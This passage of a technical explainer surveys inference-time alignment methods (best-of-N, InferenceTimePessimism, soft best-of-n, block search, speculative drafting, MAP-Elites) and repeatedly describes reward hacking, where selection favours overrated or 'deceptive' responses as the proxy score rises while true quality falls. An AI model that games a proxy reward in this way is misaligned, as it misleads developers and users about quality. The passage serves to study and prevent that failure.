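|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 47% |

True value peaks at N = 8, and from N = 45 onwards best-of-N does worse than a single sample. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. This is reward hacking, which can happen without any intent on the model's part. The reward model in this example is unrealistically accurate. It puts only 2% of random pairs in the wrong order, whereas the InstructGPT reward models ranked pairs differently from human labelers more than a quarter of the time.

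Experiments show the same rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B and chose among them with OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, used the same reward model with three language models on GSM8K. The average reward score kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

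### Coverage and the limits of selection

How well could any selection method do with a flawed reward model? In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues answer this with two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π_ref, written ε². In the invented example, it is 0.01 × 0.9², or 0.0081. The other is the coverage coefficient, which compares π_ref with a distribution π_good that one would like to match:

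C = average of π_good(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), with y drawn from π_good

If π_ref is right 20% of the time, and π_good gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as π_ref, then each correct answer is five times as likely under π_good as under π_ref, so C is 5. A higher C means good responses are rarer in the original model.

Regret is the average true reward of π_good minus that of the selection method. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the model allows, there is a problem on which regret is at least

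¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. More samples cannot remove it, because they contain no information about where the reward model is wrong. The bound describes the hardest problems, and a typical task may be much easier.

Best-of-N can fall short of even this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

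C/N + √(N · ε²)

The term C/N shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The term √(N · ε²) grows, because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, including one that the reward model badly overrates. Setting N proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3) balances the two terms and leaves a regret of about (C · ε²)^(1/3). If better training cut ε to an eighth, the unavoidable regret would also fall to an eighth, but this bound would fall only to a quarter. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N has regret this large, so a tighter proof could not close the gap.

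However, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the limit if no response is much more likely under π_good than under π_ref. This condition holds for tasks with right and wrong answers. In the example with 20% correct answers, the largest ratio of the two probabilities is 5, the same as the average. Huang and colleagues therefore expect their improved method to matter more when quality comes in degrees, as with the soundness of a whole proof.

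### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and how strongly the selection relies on the score. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which uses N to set only the amount of computation and a separate parameter, β, to set how cautious the selection is.

1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the samples is 1. This quantity is the weight of each response, and responses that score below λ get a weight of zero.
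3. Go through the responses and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.
4. If the system accepts none of them, return one extra sample.

In the invented example with β = 0.1 and many samples, the threshold is 0.57. Mediocre responses get a weight of 0, good ones 3.3 and deceptive ones 4.3. Multiplying by the original shares gives 96% good responses and 4% deceptive ones, for an expected true value of 0.87. This is higher than best-of-N achieves at any N, and it does not fall as N grows.

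InferenceTimePessimism works here because its weights increase linearly with the score. A response that scores slightly higher than the rest gets only slightly more weight, however many samples the system draws. The weights in π* grow exponentially with the score, so an overrated response can dominate. Huang and colleagues show that π* can fail to reach their limit whatever the value of β. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, sampling from π* by this accept-or-reject procedure can also take on the order of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples, while InferenceTimePessimism needs on the order of 10, apart from a logarithmic factor.

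The team generated 20,000 responses to each prompt and drew repeated subsamples from them. On GSM8K with OASST as the reward model, as N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while that of InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β kept rising. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy with a budget of 8,192 responses, relative to a single sample from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The margins of error are about one per cent.

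| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61% | +0.87% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.10% | +5.61% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.12% | +12.03% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.12% | +12.44% |

With the weakest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism prevented a loss but produced no clear gain. With the two largest reward models, the selection rules did equally well within the margin of error. Replacing OASST with ARMO-RM improved best-of-N far more than changing the selection rule did, so a developer with a poor reward model should probably replace it first. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each test but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, a value at which reward hacking is likely to be severe.

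### Judging by win rate

Whether best-of-N is a poor method depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) analyse its win rate, the probability that its response is truly better than a fresh sample from π_ref, with ties counted as half. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure, up to a logarithmic factor. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the two groups make different assumptions.

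| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate |
| Reward model's error | Average squared difference from the true reward | Share of random pairs put in the wrong order |
| Distance from π_good to π_ref | Average probability ratio, C | Probability out of reach when ratios cannot exceed M |

Sriraman and Block point out that doubling every score would leave best-of-N's choices unchanged but change the squared error. Reward models also learn from comparisons between responses, so a true numerical reward may not exist in any useful sense. Sriraman and Block measure distance by adding up, across responses, any amount by which a response's probability under π_good exceeds M times its probability under π_ref. If π_good always returns one response that π_ref produces 1% of the time, the distance is 0.5 at M = 50 and zero at M = 100.

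If e is the share of wrongly ordered pairs and E_M is this distance, they show that best-of-N's regret in win rate is at most roughly N · e + E_N. They also show that no method can guarantee regret below about the smallest value of M · e + E_M over all M, which best-of-N achieves when N is chosen well. The harder problems that Huang and colleagues construct depend on rare responses with very large errors in value, and such responses barely affect a win rate.

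If the deceptive response in the example recommended a fatal dose of a drug and had a true value of −100 instead of 0.1, the expected true value at N = 8 would drop from 0.82 to about −7. The win rate would stay at 0.76, because a lost comparison counts the same however bad the response is. Win rate is therefore a sensible target for a chatbot whose users merely prefer some answers to others, but it is dangerous for a product in which a rare answer can do serious harm.

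A large N can still lead to reward hacking under either measure. In the example, the win rate reaches 0.76 at N = 9 and falls to 0.45 at N = 64, which is worse than using the model without selection. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws N samples and returns a random one from the top N/M by score, rounded up. With N = 64 and M = 4, it picks one of the 16 highest-scoring responses. Its bound is M · e + E_M + 1/N, so a larger N can only improve the guarantee. In the example, M = 4 gives an expected true value of 0.87 as N grows.

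The variant is much simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, and Sriraman and Block construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism's regret in win rate is arbitrarily many times larger. But their argument for the variant is based on proofs, and the developer still has to choose M. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when results don't need to keep improving as N grows.

### Tuning the strength of selection

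*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced another way to select less aggressively. The system samples and scores n responses as before, but draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/β). If two candidates score 0.9 and 1.0 and β is 0.1, it returns the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large one gives a random sample. As n grows, the output distribution approaches π*, and its KL divergence from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

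The table compares the selection rules on the invented example, assuming many samples for every rule except best-of-N.

| Selection rule | Suitable setting | True value | Overly aggressive setting | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 8 | 0.82 | N = 64 | 0.52 |
| Soft best-of-n | β = 0.1 | 0.82 | β = 0.02 | 0.23 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.1 | 0.87 | β = 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 4 | 0.87 | M = 64 | 0.39 |

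Every rule fails if the developer sets it to rely too heavily on the score. InferenceTimePessimism and the top-1/M rule remove the danger of drawing too many samples, but the developer must still set β or M using information about true quality.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking for all such settings. Let θ be the strength of selection, such as N, so that raising θ increases both the average score and the KL divergence from π_ref. Reward hacking occurs when, beyond some value of θ, the average true reward is always lower than at that value, even though the average score keeps rising. The largest such value is the hacking threshold, which is N = 8 in the invented example.

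They also state a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, average true reward changes direction at most once as θ grows. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose a response has a true value of 1 if its score lies between the 40th and 70th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N then averages 0.31 at N = 1, 0.35 at N = 2, 0.12 at N = 10 and 0.63 at N = 100, so it changes direction twice. Best-of-N is guaranteed a single peak if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases, which is the usual worry. Testing a few values of N beyond the first drop is still worthwhile.

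HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, needs a set of responses with both scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to percentiles, then solves for the strength at which the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-N, with r(u) as the true reward at percentile u, the equation is

∫ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u from 0 to 1

In the invented example the solution is N = 8.3, which HedgeTune rounds to 8. The same approach sets β for soft best-of-n.

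In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. When 5% of responses had misleading scores, a tuned soft best-of-n gained about 10% in true reward over ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Small reward models selected the responses, and a larger one, AlpacaRM, supplied the "true" reward. Where the true reward peaked at some strength of selection, tuning found that peak. For some of the small reward models, any selection lowered the true reward, so the best setting was not to select. Because AlpacaRM is also a learned scorer, this test measures agreement between reward models and may miss flaws that they share.

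### Choosing N

A developer can find the peak directly by testing on prompts that were not used to train the reward model or tune the system.

1. Collect a few hundred prompts from real use and sample a pool of, say, 64 responses to each.
2. Score every response with the reward model that will make the selection.
3. Get trusted labels from people, an exact checker or another source independent of the reward model.
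4. Calculate the true quality of best-of-N for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plot it against N alongside the average score.
5. Choose the N at the peak, or a smaller one if the difference is not worth the cost.
6. Confirm the gain over N = 1 on new prompts.

There is no need to generate new samples for each N. Schweisthal and colleagues reuse one pool by averaging over every possible subset of N responses, which has a short formula. If a pool of M responses has no ties, the response that ranks k-th from the bottom wins in a share of subsets equal to

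(k−1 choose N−1) / (M choose N)

With four responses and N = 2, the responses, ordered from lowest to highest score, are chosen in 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the possible pairs. The estimate for that prompt is the sum of the responses' true values, each multiplied by its share. The pool should be larger than the largest N under test, because only one subset exists when N equals the pool size M.

Labelling 64 responses to each of 300 prompts would take 19,200 labels. An alternative is to put each prompt's responses in random order and label only the highest-scoring response among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. This needs at most seven labels per prompt, or 2,100 in all, but produces a noisier curve.

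Schweisthal and colleagues need only one label per prompt, such as a user's rating of the answer the system gave. They weight each label by how much more or less often best-of-N would return a response of that rank. For a response at the 90th percentile, the weight is 2.9 at N = 4 but only 0.08 at N = 64. At the 99th percentile and N = 64, it is 34. Estimates for a large N therefore depend on the few labelled responses that happened to score near the top. To reduce the noise, the method also uses a model to predict each response's reward and corrects the predictions with the labels.

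In a simulation with known true values, the 95% confidence intervals from this method were 0.052 wide at N = 8 and 0.455 wide at N = 256. They contained the true value about 94% of the time at both settings. Using the model's predictions without the correction gave narrow intervals that never contained the true value, with an average error of 0.369 at N = 256.

Because the estimates are uncertain, the N with the highest estimate may do harm. Schweisthal and colleagues offer a safer rule. For each candidate N, it calculates a lower confidence limit for the improvement over N = 1, adjusted for the number of candidates. It then chooses the N with the highest limit, or stays at N = 1 if no limit is above zero. On GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B and OASST, this rule made fewer harmful choices than taking the highest estimate, and always using N = 256 often did harm.

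A single curve for all prompts can hide differences between them. A reward model that judges summaries well may misjudge answers to legal questions, so separate curves for the main types of request are worth the extra labels. The developer must also remeasure after changing the language model, the prompt or the reward model, because any of these changes can move the peak.

### Working without trusted labels

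Developers who say they have no trusted labels can often collect a small number. People can compare 100 pairs of responses, each with one response chosen at N = 1 and one at N = 16, without being told which setting produced which. If the two settings were equally good, the standard error of the win rate would be 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 60% or more would be fair evidence that selection helps. When people cannot judge the answers, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge, or a stronger reward model that would be too expensive for everyday use. The substitute has to make different mistakes from the reward model that selects the responses. If both reward length, for example, the substitute's scores will keep rising with N as the answers get longer.

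Yu and colleagues reduce reward hacking by lowering the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary responses from the language model and no quality labels. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike its training data, so the system subtracts its squared error, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the score. This requires access to the reward model's internals, but not the language model's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512, with the network trained only on GSM8K responses.

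| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the score worked best, which suggests that OASST was of little use there. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 ranged from 72.5% with a light penalty to 81.0% with a heavy one, and finding the right weight requires some labelled answers. The penalty also lowers the scores of excellent but unusual responses. Yu and colleagues tested the method with only one language model, on questions with a single correct answer, so its value for open-ended writing is uncertain.

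If the developer uses none of these checks, a small N still limits how much selection can amplify the model's flaws. Best-of-4 already outscores a fresh sample 80% of the time, and it can make any flaw at most four times as common as in the original model. Before raising N, the developer can sample a few hundred responses to each of a handful of prompts and read the highest-scoring ones. If those are padded, evasive or confidently wrong, a larger N will return responses like them more often.

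## Steering a response while it is being written

Best-of-N generates every candidate in full, including those that go wrong in the first sentence. A system can instead score candidates while they are still short, drop the weak ones and continue from the best. It then uses fewer tokens finishing bad responses, and each later choice builds on a better beginning.

Suppose a response has four blocks of 32 tokens. Each block has a 30% chance of being good, whatever came before it, and a scorer always separates good blocks from bad ones. A single sampled response has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of being good throughout. Block search samples eight versions of the first block and keeps the best, then samples eight continuations of it and keeps the best of those, and so on until the response is complete.

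| Method | Tokens generated | Reward calls | Chance that all four blocks are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1,024 | 8 | 6% |
| Block search, 8 per block | 1,024 | 32 | 79% |
| Best-of-191 | 24,448 | 191 | 79% |

This advantage depends on the scorer. If the scorer chose a bad opening for one in five of the prompts that had a good one available, the 79% would fall to about 63%, and more samples in the later blocks could not recover the loss.

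### Scoring unfinished text

Most reward models learn from comparisons of complete responses, so a partial response is unlike anything in their training data. These models may give a low score to a good explanation because its conclusion is missing, or a high score to a polite opening that leads to a poor response. The search instead needs to predict the average reward the frozen model would earn if it finished the response, which researchers call the value of the partial response. If 80% of the completions of an opening earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the opening's value is 0.8, whatever score the reward model gives the opening itself.

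Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, measured how well an ordinary reward model's score for a partial response predicts its score for the complete one. On 50 prompts, the correlation between the two was 0.51 after the first of four blocks and 0.97 after the third. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.42 after the first block, meaning that the model ordered about 71% of pairs the same way as it did once the responses were complete. Quamar and colleagues call partial scores strongly predictive, which is fair for the later blocks but overstated for the first.

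### Choosing each token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply an ordinary reward model at every token.

1. The language model lists its k most probable next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each of these tokens added.
3. The system multiplies each reward by a weight w and adds it to the token's log-probability.
4. It appends the token with the highest total, or samples one according to the totals, and repeats.

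Suppose "Sure" has a log-probability of −0.5 and a reward of −1, while "Sorry" has a log-probability of −1.2 and a reward of 0.2. At w = 0.5, the totals are −1.0 and −1.1, so the system still writes "Sure". At w = 1.5, they are −2.0 and −0.9, so it writes "Sorry". With k = 10, a response of 128 tokens requires 1,280 calls to the reward model, although the model can reuse most of its computation from one token to the next.

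The main test used a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with always choosing the most probable token. However, the reward was calculated by the same model that guided the text. In a more independent test on 300 prompts, GPT-4 preferred ARGS or called a tie 64.33% of the time. Counting ties as successes inflates this figure, since two equally good methods would each score 60% if a fifth of the comparisons were ties.

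Setting the weight too high made the responses less coherent. Beyond a certain weight, even the average reward fell, which Khanov and colleagues think happens because the system favors short-term reward. The best weight also varies between tasks. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which used ARGS as a baseline, set the weight w to 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.5 for four other benchmarks.

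Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the value of partial responses. One way is to sample complete responses from the frozen model, score them, and train the scorer to predict the final reward from every partial version. The other uses the fact that the value of a partial response equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the token probabilities. This second way can learn from existing responses, but it needs the frozen model's token probabilities during training. At each step, the system then samples the next token z with probability proportional to

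π_ref(z | x, text so far) · exp(λ · V(x, text so far, z))

where V is the predicted value and λ sets the strength of guidance. The formula resembles the one for ARGS, but V estimates where the response is heading instead of grading a fragment. According to Mudgal and colleagues, a scorer trained for one model also works on another without further training, and a system can combine scorers for several rewards.

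### Choosing each block

Mudgal and colleagues also use the prefix scorer to choose among K sampled blocks of M tokens, as in the worked example. A user can start reading after the first block is chosen, while best-of-N has to finish every candidate. They tested controlled decoding with small PaLM 2 models on response length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries. Block search reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. Their reward and win-rate measures both use the reward that the scorer learned to predict, so the results show that block search optimises that reward efficiently but don't show that the responses are better.

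*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar reduction in sampling on 1,024 HH-RLHF prompts. Choosing among four 16-token blocks at each step gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 whole responses of 256 tokens.

Block search gets some of its efficiency from selecting more aggressively. Best-of-30 has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most 2.4 nats, while choosing among 30 candidates in each of four blocks can reach 9.7, because each block can add as much as 2.4. Mudgal and colleagues considered only KL values below 10, since earlier work had found clear overfitting to the reward beyond that. Block search can therefore reach the range where reward hacking occurs with far fewer samples per choice than best-of-N.

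### Spending more on the opening

Quamar and colleagues divide the samples unevenly between blocks. Best-of-30 with 128-token responses generates 3,840 tokens, enough for 120 blocks of 32 tokens. A uniform schedule samples 30 versions of each of the four blocks in a response, while one of their "decay" schedules samples 64 versions of the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 of the later ones. A "growth" schedule reverses this order.

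A decay schedule selects most heavily in the first block because openings differ most. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the variance of the reward scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. But the reward model predicts the final score least well from the first block, so the schedule makes its largest selection with its least reliable scores.

The main experiment tested eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. Small reward models guided the search for harmless responses and positive film reviews. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps, guided it for GSM8K. GPT-4.1, which did not guide the search, compared each result with an unsteered response from the same model. The table gives the percentage of wins, averaged over the eight models. The figures for decay and growth are also averaged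 over three schedules each.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| HarmfulQA (harmful questions) | 79.1 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| IMDb (positive reviews) | 80.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 55.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.4 |

Most of the gain over best-of-N comes from working in blocks. The decay schedule scores only 1 to 2 points higher than the uniform one. It also takes 120 reward calls per response, compared with 30 for best-of-N, which matters little with a small scorer but could matter with a large one.

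The GSM8K figures measure how often a judge preferred the steered response, not accuracy. The judge's instructions favoured correct answers, but also numbered steps and longer explanations. The software that applied the process reward model looked for markers such as "Step 1" to decide where to score, so the search may have favoured the same format as the judge's instructions. Some models' steered responses lost to their unsteered ones. The decay schedules won only 39.9% of comparisons for Llama-2-7B and 19.1% for Pythia-6.9B. Weak mathematical ability can't explain this by itself, because both responses came from the same model. Quamar and colleagues suspect the reward model, and note that some base models wrote no step markers for it to use.

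A front-loaded schedule is right only when the opening is the difficult part. Suppose a response has four blocks and 32 samples to divide among them. Each sample has a 10% chance of being good for one block and a 50% chance for the other three. If the difficult block comes first, sampling 17, 5, 5 and 5 versions produces at least one good version of every block 76% of the time, compared with 56% for 8 of each. If the difficult block comes last, the same schedule succeeds only 38% of the time. Quamar and colleagues give a plot twist and a program's final return statement as examples of important late text.

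### Going back

These methods all keep the text they have already chosen. A rewinding system instead evaluates the text at intervals and, if the evaluation is poor, returns to an earlier point and tries another continuation. This can undo an early mistake, but only if the evaluation detects it. RAIN, a method from 2023, has the language model evaluate its own unfinished text, so it needs no separate reward model. Quamar and colleagues argue that self-evaluation leaves the quality problem unsolved, but their baselines did not include RAIN. Their objection is still plausible, given how often GPT-4 rejected its own correct graph colourings.

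### Drafting with a smaller model

Sampling many candidates from a large model is slow, so *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small draft model to write most of them.

1. The draft model writes n versions of the next reasoning step.
2. A process reward model scores each version, and both language models calculate its probability.
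3. The system adds β · log(π_target/π_draft) to each score, where π_target is the large model's probability for that version.
4. It picks one version by soft best-of-n, using the adjusted scores.
5. If the adjusted score is at least 0.5, the system keeps the step. Otherwise the large model writes n new versions and the system picks among those by soft best-of-n.

The large model can calculate the probability of existing text in one pass, but writing that text would take one pass per token. The adjustment cancels the draft model's probabilities, because π_draft · (π_target/π_draft) · exp(r/β) equals π_target · exp(r/β). With enough samples, step 4 therefore approximates the large model's reward-weighted distribution, as long as the draft model gives some probability to everything the large model might write.

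In one problem, the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5. The reward model scored this step 0.998, but the adjusted score was 0.148, and the large model replaced the figure with 5.4186. With β set to 0.05, the drop in score implies that the large model assigned the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the draft model did. The same adjustment sometimes rejects correct steps that the large model would have worded differently.

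Geuter and colleagues tested the method on five sets of maths and science questions and graded the final answers for correctness, not by the guiding reward model's scores. The table gives results for a Qwen3 draft model with 1.7 billion parameters and a large Qwen3 model with 14 billion. Multiplying the average time per step by the average number of steps gives the approximate time per problem.

| Who writes the steps | n | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
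|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model only | 16 | 58.5% | 26 |
| Draft model, with the large model as backup | 4 | 65.2% | 15 |
| Draft model, with the large model as backup | 16 | 66.9% | 33 |
| Large model only | 1 | 67.5% | 14 |
| Large model only | 4 | 68.9% | 21 |
| Large model only | 16 | 69.4% | 45 |

Geuter and colleagues report that the combined method is up to 28% faster than the large model alone when both use the same number of samples per step (n). With the Qwen2.5-Math models, this time saving had disappeared by n = 64. The large model alone with one sample per step was also slightly more accurate than the combined method with 16, and took less than half the time. Before adding a second model, a developer should therefore compare the combined method with the large model alone at a smaller n.

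### Sampling from the reward-weighted distribution

Keeping the best block raises the score but does not sample from π*, the distribution that best balances reward against distance from π_ref. Sampling from π* one step at a time requires judging each partial response by its soft value, log E[exp(r/β)], rather than its average reward. Suppose β = 1, and one opening always leads to a reward of 1 while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 1, but π* favours the second because it gives exponentially more weight to high rewards. The soft value is 1 for the first opening and 1.43 for the second.

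A system that can compute the soft value v can sample from π* by rejection. It draws a next step from the frozen model and accepts it with probability exp(v − B), where B is an upper bound on v. If B is far above the proposals' values, the system rejects most of them. With B = 5 and values near 1, it accepts only about one proposal in 55.

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, replace the fixed B with a learned baseline that depends on the text so far. If the baseline is 1.5, the system accepts a proposal with value 1 about 61% of the time. It always accepts proposals whose value exceeds the baseline, which makes the sampling slightly inexact. A setting δ limits how often values may exceed the baseline, so a smaller δ makes sampling more accurate but requires more computation. Madhow and colleagues prove a bound on the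 resulting error, although errors in the estimated soft values add to it.

The method was tested on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The model had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. Software checked the letters, so no learned reward model judged the result.

| Method | Average reward | Cost, in ordinary responses |
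|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Learned baseline | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Rejection with a fixed B | 0.923 | 12.60 |

The compute figures exclude training the value and baseline functions. In a second test, on 102 new prompts for polite but firm replies, the method again gave more reward for the compute it used than best-of-N, but the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final score in that test. The experiments do not include ordinary left-to-right models, which the theory also covers, and Madhow and colleagues say larger tests are still needed.

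### Signs of failure

Broken fluency is the easiest failure to see. Responses start to repeat themselves, change subject between blocks or use odd words that the scorer rates highly. Lowering the guidance weight or using longer blocks should help. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to another language model, can be low even when this happens, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In one of Quamar and colleagues' tests, with DeepSeek-7B on HarmfulQA, the decay schedule improved perplexity from 37.8 to 10.7 but slightly worsened two other measures. The similarity of neighbouring sentences fell from 0.35 to 0.32, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.74 to 0.70.

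Early commitment to a bad opening is harder to spot, because the finished response may read well. To test for this, a developer can save every candidate first block for about 50 prompts, have the frozen model complete each candidate ten times, and score the completions with a trusted check. If the chosen opening often has a lower average score than one the system discarded, the scorer is misjudging partial text. The developer can then use a longer first block, keep two or three openings for longer before choosing one, or train a prefix scorer on the saved completions.

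The reward can also rise without people preferring the responses more. To detect this reward hacking, the developer can raise w or K in stages and run the same blind comparisons as for best-of-N at each stage. Because block search selects repeatedly within each response, these tests should start at a small K, such as 2 or 4, even if best-of-16 worked well with the same reward model.

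## Searching for responses that are both good and varied

Best-of-N and block search each return a single response, but some tasks call for several good, different ones. A novelist may want ten possible endings. Someone who asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre may want to hear the main positions, not just the one the model is most likely to give. A team testing a model needs varied requests, because a hundred rewordings of one request mostly test the same thing. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* describes users who look through many options before making a final choice. Methods designed to vary a small set of answers start producing repeats long before these users have seen enough.

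Searching for quality alone rarely produces such a set. Suppose a model writes puns and anecdotes equally often, and the reward model gives every pun 0.9 and every anecdote 0.8. Best-of-8 returns an anecdote only if all eight samples are anecdotes, which happens on average once in 256 runs. Ten runs will probably return ten puns, although the anecdotes are almost as good. A search that generates new responses by imitating its best ones has the same problem, since near-copies of a high-scoring response also score well and soon fill the pool.

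### MAP-Elites and its archive

Quality-diversity algorithms compare each response only with others of the same kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. The developer chooses one or more axes along which responses should vary and divides them into a grid of cells called the archive. Each cell stores the best response of its kind found so far. After placing one or more seed responses in the archive, the algorithm repeats four steps.

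1. Choose a stored response at random as the parent.
2. Vary the parent to make a new response.
3. Score the new response for quality and find the cell that matches its kind.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or holds a response of lower quality. Otherwise, discard it.

The QD score is the sum of the best quality value found in each cell, and an empty cell counts as zero. In this invented example, the responses are short opinions about charging drivers to enter a city. The five cells are "strongly against", "against", "neutral", "for" and "strongly for", and quality runs from 0 to 1.

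| Step | Parent | New response | Quality | Result | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | For | 0.60 | Stored as the seed | 0.60 |
| 1 | For | Strongly for | 0.50 | Stored in an empty cell | 1.10 |
| 2 | Strongly for | For | 0.70 | Replaces the seed | 1.20 |
| 3 | For | For | 0.65 | Discarded | 1.20 |
| 4 | For | Neutral | 0.40 | Stored in an empty cell | 1.60 |
| 5 | Neutral | Against | 0.80 | Stored in an empty cell | 2.40 |
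| 6 | Against | Neutral | 0.70 | Replaces the 0.40 response | 2.70 |

The weak neutral response from step 4 led to the best response in the archive. A search that kept only the two highest-scoring responses would have discarded it, because two responses in favour had already scored 0.70 and 0.65.

Very different archives can have the same QD score. Five mediocre responses scoring 0.54 each would also add up to 2.70, so the share of cells filled and the average quality of the stored responses are worth reporting too. Papers on these algorithms usually call the share of cells filled "coverage", which differs from the coverage of a reference model.

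### Language models as judges of quality and kind

MAP-Elites needs a way to score each response's quality and a way to measure what kind of response it is, and neither is easy to program for a story. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models to do both and to write new responses. Their method, QDAIF, puts a few existing texts into a prompt that starts with words such as "Here is a random example of", and a 13-billion-parameter model writes another. Each search starts with three handwritten examples.

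To score quality, QDAIF asks a second model whether the text is a good example on the requested topic. It then compares the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" rather than using the model's written answer. For instance, if "yes" had probability 0.72 and "no" had 0.08, the score would be 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. To determine the kind of text, QDAIF asks a question such as whether an opinion is positive or negative and compares those two words in the same way.

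Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower towards both ends of the scale, because equal changes in the model's confidence don't match equal differences to a reader. With 20 cells of equal width, every opinion scoring above 0.95 would share one cell, even if some were mildly positive and others ecstatic.

The experiments tested QDAIF on opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food, which varied in sentiment, and on stories about a spy and a politician, which varied in genre (romance to horror), ending (happy to tragic) or both. Every method ran for 2,000 iterations with each of five random seeds. The four baselines used the same handwritten examples but differed in how they chose examples for later prompts. QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all of them on every task, but the model that guided QDAIF also graded the texts.

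The team also had six annotators, all co-authors or colleagues, rate the quality of texts from 1 to 5 and sort them into categories without knowing which method had produced each one. The table shows averages over three tasks. The human QD score adds up the annotators' quality ratings over the categories they recognised, and sets in the study scored 0.606 on average.

| Method | Human QD score | Quality rating | Agreement of AI with people | Agreement between people |
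|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% | 87% |
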